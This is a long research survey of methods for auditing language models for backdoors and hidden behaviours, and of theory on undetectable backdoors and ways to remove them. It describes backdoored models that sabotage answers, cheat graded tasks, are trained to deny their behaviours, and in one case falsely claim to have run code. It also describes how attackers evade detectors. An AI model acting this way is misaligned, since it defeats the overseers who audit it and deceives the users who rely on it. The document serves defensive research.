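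The auditor runs a second set of prompts through both models and gives each prompt x a score:

s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_suspect(x), h_reference(x))]

Here h is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score is zero if the two activations point the same way in every layer, and it grows as their directions diverge. The suspect model doesn't have to generate any text. The scores rank the prompts, and a person then has to read and interpret the ranking.

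Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models from several families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain similar ones. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

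They measured the rankings with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher the nearer the relevant groups are to the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, ranking it third scores 0.5, and ranking it 100th scores 0.15. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Villain's quotations for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
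| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Slanted policy answers for federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sleeper agent with a fixed deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak wrapped in lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak by memorised string, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak by memorised string, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 |
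| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The first eight rows are backdoors, and all scored well above chance. The Harry Potter backdoor had the largest margin and the sleeper agent the lowest score. The signal for censorship was much weaker, and for DeepSeek it was barely above chance.

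The perfect score is limited evidence because only one group was relevant, and that model had received nearly all its later training on graded tasks. The researchers acknowledge that it might differ from the reference on such prompts even if it had not learned to cheat.

### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

The Harry Potter backdoor responds only to people who express an obsession with the books. To distinguish them from people who just mention the books, the suspect model has to compute something extra for any prompt about Harry Potter, including those it answers normally. The reference model never learned this computation, so the two models also diverge on prompts similar to the trigger. Groups of prompts that were about Harry Potter but expressed no obsession scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and groups expressing obsession with another fictional franchise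 scored about three above it.

This is useful because an auditor is far more likely to have a prompt near the trigger than the trigger itself. It can also reveal the parts of a compound condition. The backdoor for federal officials is triggered when a user both claims to work for the government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from supposed civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither kind reliably set off the payload.

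These prompts may also stand out simply because the suspect was trained on near misses and the reference was not. The researchers trained their own four backdoors on triggered prompts and a similar number of near misses paired with normal answers, so the two models could differ on the near misses even without a backdoor. The researchers checked whether groups relevant to one suspect also scored highly for the others, and mostly they did not. This shows that the ranking depends on the suspect, but it doesn't distinguish a backdoor about Harry Potter from harmless training on the same prompts. A control trained on the same prompts with only normal answers, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, would distinguish the two.

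An arbitrary string is not close in meaning to other text. For the two jailbreaks with memorised strings, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes. An auditor would learn that someone had probably tampered with refusal, but not what the string was or where to look for it. Even this clue is somewhat uncertain, because the public model in these two tests was related to the suspect models but trained separately, and separately trained models often differ in what they refuse.

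The audit works much less well when the two models are less closely related. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two Qwen backdoors with a copy made from Llama 3.1 8B, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, where chance would give 0.28. The ten highest-ranked groups then included few or no relevant ones.

The researchers also tried to train a Harry Potter backdoor that their method would miss. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor, and an attacker who calculates an edit doesn't have to train a model towards two conflicting goals.

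### Features of the difference

A ranking shows which prompts are suspicious but not what the suspect does differently on them. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, might help with this. An autoencoder trained on a single model's activations mostly learns features of ordinary text, and the backdoor is a tiny part of that. Researchers can instead train it on the difference between two models' activations for the same token:

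Δh = h_suspect − h_base

The autoencoder turns Δh into a list of feature values f, then tries to rebuild Δh from f. Training minimises

|Δh − rebuilt Δh|² + λ·(sum of the feature values)

The second term keeps most features at zero, so each nonzero feature should represent a recurring kind of change. A backdoor that shifts activations in a consistent direction should therefore have its own feature.

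Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this design with a crosscoder, which takes both models' activations side by side and has to rebuild both. The test model, SmolLM2, has only 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave one year and safe code when it gave another. For each design, Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest, and scored it by

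score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

At the main layer tested, the best feature from the difference design scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. This seemingly large gap is hard to interpret without some explanation of both scores.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. The test counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, giving an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The design may therefore be better than its score suggests, but this test can't measure by how much.

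The crosscoder did worse than guessing. Flagging 5% of the samples at random would catch about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.08. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01, which suggests that most of its features hardly activated, so it may have been badly trained. Kumar notes that the version used has a known weakness and that a newer one might narrow the gap. The crosscoder did better in one later layer of one model, where it reached 0.235.

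The study covers one backdoor in one very small model. Kumar also chose the best feature, out of as many as 30,720, by checking which samples contained the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. The comparison is decent evidence that a backdoor can show up clearly in activation differences, but it doesn't show that such an auditor would recognise it there.

An auditor who disables a feature because it detects the trigger well could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed triggers made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch.

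In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed, and found this simpler method about as good as one based on sparse autoencoders. They tested it on general changes in behaviour, though, and a description based on ordinary replies can't include a payload that never appeared in them.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

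Microsoft's trigger scanner needs no reference model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models often memorise the examples used to poison them, and that a simple prompt can make them repeat these examples. The prompt contains only the marker that opens a user's turn. The suspect model continues it by writing a user message, which often resembles one from its training data. In 12 poisoned versions of the small model Phi-4-mini, the repeated text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

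The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring. It cuts these into short sequences and puts each in front of a few harmless questions to look for three signs of a trigger:

- The words of the question pay little attention to the candidate, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next words.
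- The reply that the model gave without the candidate becomes unlikely.

The scanner adds these up, keeps the ten best candidates, and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The method also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. For one of those five, the recovered text didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

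The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger because trained backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. But adversarial training can make a sleeper agent respond more selectively to its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use further training to remove the responses to partial triggers.

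Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short samples from their Harry Potter model without giving it a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This isn't a direct test of Microsoft's method, because they didn't run the full scanner and their trigger is a theme with no fixed wording, but it shows that sampling without a prompt won't always expose a backdoor made by training. Their own score ranked that sample second out of 512, so the two methods might work well together.

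A model edited by calculation has no poisoned training data to repeat, and SteerEdit never trains the model to write the trigger. The scanner's first step should therefore find nothing, though none of these studies tested this. The later steps could still be useful with candidate triggers from another source, such as a ranking of the vocabulary by how strongly each token activates the edit. The auditor would also have to use harmful requests as test questions, because SteerEdit's payload is compliance with such requests, and adding its trigger to a harmless question might change the answer very little.

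### People and agents as auditors

Auditors combine tools and investigate anything that looks odd. Researchers test this approach with auditing games, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In another game, Taylor and colleagues found that teams who could only send prompts couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The same players can't repeat a game, because they must not know the answer beforehand.

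AuditBench replaces the players with an AI agent. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained to deny having it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, but others depend on the context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a fairly generous standard.

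| Agent's tools | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and plain text continuation, many prompts at once | 58.0 |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2 |
| Chat and forced openings of replies, many prompts at once | 51.6 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools tested the model from the outside, using many varied prompts written by a second language model. The agent was bad at writing such prompts by itself. When it had to write its own prompts for the text continuation tool, it never used the tool in two thirds of its investigations.

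Tools that read or changed activations helped only with models that were easier to audit. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents describing their behaviour and then given the weaker kind of training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points for models given the stronger kind. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

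The agents often failed to use even accurate evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. The autoencoder did help with another model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified that behaviour in 8 of 16 investigations with the autoencoder and in only 1 without it.

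Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent would probably succeed more often, so the comparison between types of model is more informative than the success rates themselves. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest, so the way a hidden behaviour is trained strongly affects how often an audit succeeds. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more often a model mentioned its planted bias, the more often an agent limited to sending prompts found it, with a correlation of 0.79.

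All 56 AuditBench models got their behaviours from LoRA fine-tuning, and the model in Marks and colleagues' game was also trained, so none was made by a direct edit. The difference matters because training often teaches a model facts about its own behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models readily disclosed their behaviours until further training taught them not to.

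An agent can gain a lot from such traces. When the agent had the model that favours Anthropic's researchers write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Like Microsoft's scanner, this method relies on what the model retained from its training data. An edited model would probably have retained nothing about the behaviour that it could reveal, because the edit changes its response to a trigger without teaching it any description of that response.

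### Guessing the behaviour instead of the trigger

An auditor may have no idea what the trigger is but still be able to list the behaviours that would matter most. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test one suspected behaviour at a time by trying to teach it to the model. They fine-tune on open examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour behind a trigger should need less training to show it everywhere. They measure this with the ratio

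R = (score after training a share p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns easily.

Five models were built to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, each with a clean control. Ten standard prompting attacks did not distinguish the backdoored models from the controls, but training 5% of the parameters did so for all five behaviours. This method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours.

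The method detected a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. R for this behaviour was 0.64 when 5% of the parameters could change. R was 0 for lashing out and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the model isn't known to have.

Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, and it can't find a behaviour that the auditor hasn't thought of. Even a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known payload by searching for steering vectors that produce the payload. They identified meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but not in more realistic ones.

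The method may also have trouble detecting an edit that disables refusal. A clean chat model is already capable of complying with harmful requests, and the edit only makes it do so when the trigger appears. Training the edited model to comply with such requests in general might therefore take about as much training as it would for the clean one. This is a guess, since Kane's team tested no edited models.

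### Edits that vanish on ordinary prompts

Both Zeng and colleagues and Tanveer ran blind audits of directly edited models, but they looked mostly at the weights. No study described here has tried activation-matched fine-tuning, Microsoft's scanner or an AuditBench-style investigation on a directly edited model.

The closest measurement comes from fine-tuned models. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two ways of finding out what fine-tuning has changed without looking at the weights. One, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between the suspect's and the base model's activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts:

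δ = mean of (h_suspect − h_base)

It then ranks the vocabulary by how strongly δ points towards each token. The other, Diff Mining, lists the tokens whose scores the suspect model raises most often on ordinary text. Both rely on the fact that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject usually has a small effect on everything it writes. A model trained to bring up whales in response to a trigger may be slightly more likely to use the word even when the trigger is absent.

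On ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method in the study. But when the researchers trained the same backdoors to behave like the base model when the trigger was absent, words naming the payload dropped far down both methods' lists. The best method for comparing weights was mostly unaffected. The researchers also made backdoors that evaded weight comparisons but not these two methods, and no single method caught both kinds.

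Controls matter in these audits too, because a method can pick up what a model was trained on rather than the backdoor's payload. One method ranked refusal words highly for a model with a backdoor that disables refusal. It gave a similar result for a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor, so the ranking was evidence only that the training had involved refusals.

SteerEdit's null-space condition has a similar aim, so these methods would probably also find little in an edited model, at least if someone has fine-tuned it since the edit. If nobody has, comparing it with the original could work better, because no other changes would obscure the edit's small effect on ordinary text.

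Activation-matched fine-tuning only needs the hidden behaviour to leave a trace on prompts near the trigger, and the size of that trace depends on what "near" means. A trained backdoor about Harry Potter has to distinguish obsession from mere interest, whereas an edit built for one rare token only has to recognise that token's key in the MLP block. A prompt on a similar subject may have a very different key, so the edit may leave little trace on it. A badly chosen edit can still leak heavily, as SteerEdit did when its trigger was an everyday word.

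The scoring formula makes faint leaks harder to see. Suppose an activation has length 10, and the trigger makes the edit add a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine between the original and edited activations is 10/√125, or about 0.894, so that layer adds 1 − 0.894 = 0.106 to the score. If a neighbouring prompt receives a tenth of the shift, the cosine is 10/√100.25 and the layer adds only about 0.0012, roughly 85 times less. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried a score based on the distance between activations. That score would fall only tenfold and might suit edits better.

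Such a small difference is easier to see when the reference closely matches the suspect elsewhere. If the auditor has the true original and the suspect has had no later fine-tuning, the two would match almost exactly on ordinary prompts, and even a faint leak might be visible. But the auditor could then simply subtract one model's weights from the other's. Activation matching would be most useful when the original is missing or the edited model has had more training, and in those cases the other differences between the models could easily be larger than the leak.

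A Lazarus edit would probably be even harder to find this way, because it sits in the last MLP block and could change only the final term of the score. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a BadEdit backdoor using prompts that contained the trigger itself, so their test doesn't show how visible edits are near their triggers.

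## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be detected

Each detector covered so far looks for traces that some kind of backdoor tends to leave, so a careful enough attacker might escape them all. Cryptographers have proved that this can happen in some simple kinds of model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Other theorems show that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger when someone uses it, or make a backdoor harmless without learning whether it exists. None of these proofs deals with gated steering in an ordinary language model, but they help show what kinds of access an auditor needs.

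### Testers who can ask and testers who can look

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by slightly changing the applicant's details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

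They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if a tester who can also read every weight still can't tell. In both cases, the tester A outputs 1 for "backdoored", and what matters is the difference

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

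A backdoor counts as undetectable if every efficient tester flags backdoored and honest models at nearly the same rate. A tester that flags 30% of each, for example, can't tell them apart. Formally, the difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly the length of the secret key) grows. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so one with unlimited time might succeed. Because the definition only covers what happens as n grows, it can't be used to work out how large a particular model has to be before detection becomes impractical.

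Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that testers cannot detect if they can only query the model. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and a valid signature overrides the normal answer. A tester without the secret key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them.

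An auditor with white-box access can detect this backdoor by reading the model closely and finding the part that checks signatures. But the auditor still can't efficiently find a trigger, meaning an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Collecting examples of triggered inputs wouldn't help, since old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new message.

Further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert a neural network into one that has an extra layer and produces the same outputs, but that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can't change. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that it learned nothing.

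The white-box results cover far fewer models: two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. One kind, called random Fourier features, takes cosines of random combinations of the inputs. Its proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard even for quantum computers. The other kind uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. Its proof depends on the assumption that a problem called sparse PCA is hard.

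In both cases, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even a tester who sees the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. But the attacker triggers these backdoors by adding a multiple of one secret vector to the input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to learn the vector's direction. Neither theorem applies to modern language models, because training adjusts every layer of them.

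### A faint signal in an unknown direction

Sparse PCA (principal component analysis) looks for a direction of unusually high variance that has only a few nonzero entries. In the honest ReLU network, each neuron's list of input weights g comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker uses a distribution with a little extra variance along a secret sparse direction ν, scaled to length 1:

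honest: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θννᵀ)

Along any direction u of length 1, the variance is now 1 + θ(u·ν)², which equals 1 + θ along ν but is barely above 1 in most other directions. When the attacker moves an input along ν, the neurons' totals spread out more. ReLU sets only the negative totals to zero, so the wider spread raises the average output and can push it past the threshold for a different answer.

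Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, θ is 0.5, and ν has 100 nonzero entries of equal size. Someone who knows ν can measure the variance of the weights along it and will get about 1.5. In a network without the backdoor they would get 1, give or take about 0.014, so the backdoor is unmistakable to them.

A tester who doesn't know ν could examine the inputs one at a time, but each of the 100 affected inputs has an excess variance of only 0.5/100 = 0.005, well within the sampling error. Ordinary PCA looks for the direction with the greatest variance, but with as many neurons as inputs, chance alone produces directions with a variance of nearly 4, so the planted direction, with a variance of 1.5, doesn't stand out. Trying every possible set of 100 inputs is impractical because there are more than 10²⁴¹ of them.

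The failure of three methods doesn't rule out a better one. In theory, though, an efficient way to detect the extra variance, for suitable sizes of θ and ν, would also solve the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can solve this problem, but nobody has proved it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the guarantee is also slightly weaker than cryptographers usually require, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero too slowly to count as negligible.

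### Directions that trained classifiers already contain

Eggen and colleagues apply this idea to deep image classifiers. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs must have directions in its activations that separate the two, and the researchers argue that an attacker can use such a direction as a "backdoor channel" without adding any foreign structure. They tested the attack on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, with everyday photographs and medical images. It succeeded consistently and hardly affected accuracy on clean images. None of five established defences, including fine-pruning and a trigger-inversion method called Neural Cleanse, stopped the attack without making the model unusable.

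Eggen and colleagues show that detecting one of these backdoors amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the model's weights came from. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice, but they don't prove that solving it would also solve an established hard problem. The failure of five older defences is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The tester in their setting also has little information, because the customer receives a finished model from a service provider and has no clean copy. The direction may occur naturally, but the attacker still changes weights to exploit it, so comparing the model with a clean copy would reveal the change. They didn't test language models.

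Any proof of undetectability also depends on what counts as an honest model. Eggen and colleagues criticise a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that presents provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. The preprint's "clean" models have random noise added to their weights, which ordinary models don't. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but are very hard to understand. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation exist, any training method followed by obfuscation allows white-box undetectable backdoors.

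Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, but their construction is only theoretical. Developers of open models don't normally obfuscate them in this way, so an auditor could treat obfuscation itself as suspicious. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformer language models that no efficient tester can activate, even with full access to the weights, but didn't make the backdoors' presence fully undetectable.

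### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

Even if nobody can tell that a model contains a backdoor, a monitor might notice when an input sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F, where each function answers yes or no.
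2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins this game with high probability against every attacker. The defender can read the whole function, as in a white-box audit. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who saw it before choosing both functions could make the two cases look exactly alike.

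With unlimited computing time, the best possible probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, VC(F), measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/VC(F).

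The defender's winning strategy is to learn a replacement from the suspect function's own outputs. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender collects the function's outputs on about 200,000 random inputs, which have at most a 20% chance of including an altered one, and uses them to predict the correct output for the input under examination. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual output. Christiano and colleagues' proof limits the chance of a mistake to about 3 × 1,000/200,000, or 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a million, the same calculation gives no guarantee, and the VC dimension of a large language model is probably far higher.

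This strategy can also take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues proved a second result for defenders with realistic computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability, the class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. The reverse doesn't hold in general. They found a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function.

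Obfuscation limits what any such defence can achieve. Christiano and colleagues considered all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which cover roughly everything that a program of reasonable length can compute. They showed that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect a backdoor in this class noticeably better than by random guessing, even when the backdoor changes the answer to only one input. The theorem applies to an attacker who is free to choose and obfuscate the function, and doesn't show that ordinary training or editing would produce such a function.

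Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the result. Christiano and colleagues proved that if the tree is of polynomial size and all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many questions the current input passed through. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input passes through 20 or more questions is at most 1,000/2²⁰, about 0.1%. A backdoor that affects very few inputs can generally be reached only through a long series of questions, so an unusually long series is a good warning sign.

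This is the closest any of these proofs comes to an interpretability tool, because the defender examines how the model reached one particular answer. Thomas Read found an example of how such a method can fail in a more general setting. Two logical formulas differ on only one input, but every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that looked for a rare pattern at some gate would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on. A detector of unusual activations, such as Briglia and colleagues', might also miss a backdoor if an attacker spread the test for the trigger over many ordinary-looking steps.

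The game assumes a random trigger, which also limits how far these results apply. A model-editing method that works for almost any trigger comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but an attacker who tries many triggers and keeps the one that is hardest to detect violates it. Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in models that might learn by themselves to behave well only during training, and they acknowledge that the trigger is not random in that case either.

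### Washing out a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs even if no one can see them. Their method comes from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45 more reliably, we can pick a random number, say 60, and use the program to compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. We then use it to add 87 and 85, which gives the right answer, 72. This method can work even if the program always fails on 27 + 45. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of failing, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many random numbers is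 almost always right.

The same idea works for a suspect model if its correct outputs follow a simple enough pattern. For a linear pattern, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line through the input and runs the model on both. If the output is 7 at a distance of 2 along the line and 9 at a distance of 3, the output at the input should be 3. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. This works even if the attacker has corrupted the model's outputs everywhere near the input, because most of the random points are far away.

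All the theorems require that inputs are spread uniformly over their range. Here δ is the error that the defender is willing to accept.

| What the correct answers must be close to | How accurate the suspect must be | What the defender obtains | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no inputs | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² | A complete clean model, with an error just above the suspect's limit | Needed |
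| A linear function of n numbers | Within δ/20n on most inputs | An answer within δ for any input | Not needed |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | Within about δ/n on most inputs | An answer within about δ/n^(1/10), correct on average | Needed |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Within δ/O(nd²)ᵈ on all but a small share of inputs (less than 1/20d) | An answer within δ for any input | Not needed |

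A function of yes/no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parity terms, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least τ. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which terms matter, then re-estimates their weights from trusted examples. The resulting model is almost the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

With 100 input numbers and a linear pattern, the method can guarantee answers within 1 unit of the correct ones only if the suspect model is usually within 0.0005. With a polynomial of degree 3, the possible error grows by a factor of around 900³, or 729 million, before counting a further constant. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the correct answers have no structure, the defender can do no better than learning them from scratch. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a text follows any of the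 patterns in the table, so the method can't yet clean a language model.

The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems assume that the tester knows what honest models look like in general but has no trusted copy of the model being tested. If an attacker added the backdoor to an existing model, comparing the weights of the two versions would reveal the change. With only query access to the original, a tester could not efficiently find any difference caused by the signature backdoor. In the random-feature networks, the backdoor is present from the first random number, so there is no earlier clean version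 to compare against.

For those networks, the remedy is to control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which is secure if at least one server is honest. The company would then prove that it had run the agreed training program with those numbers on the agreed data. Revealing its own random numbers afterwards isn't enough, because the theorem holds even when the tester can see them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training, and it doesn't protect a customer who relies on the company to choose the training method.

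Records of how a model was built can also help against obfuscation. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, the attacker starts with a secret key and builds the backdoored function from a damaged version of that key. A defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model's whole training history might similarly help a defender detect some hidden behaviour that is undetectable from the finished weights alone.

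The theorems also show only that some undetectable backdoors exist, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor made by a simpler method will be undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common method can't hide its trigger rule in this way. The proof assumes that the attacker adds the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used. The attacker can install the backdoor only if training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from some number of labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of examples can then run the same training to recover the rule.

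Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule depended on a random key that made it as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem is to solve.

The defender in this proof already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko's result therefore helps someone investigating a known incident more than someone deciding whether to install a model. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as SteerEdit and Lazarus do. But nobody has proved that those edits are undetectable, and Zeng and colleagues' detector found most of the Lazarus edits from statistics of the weights alone.
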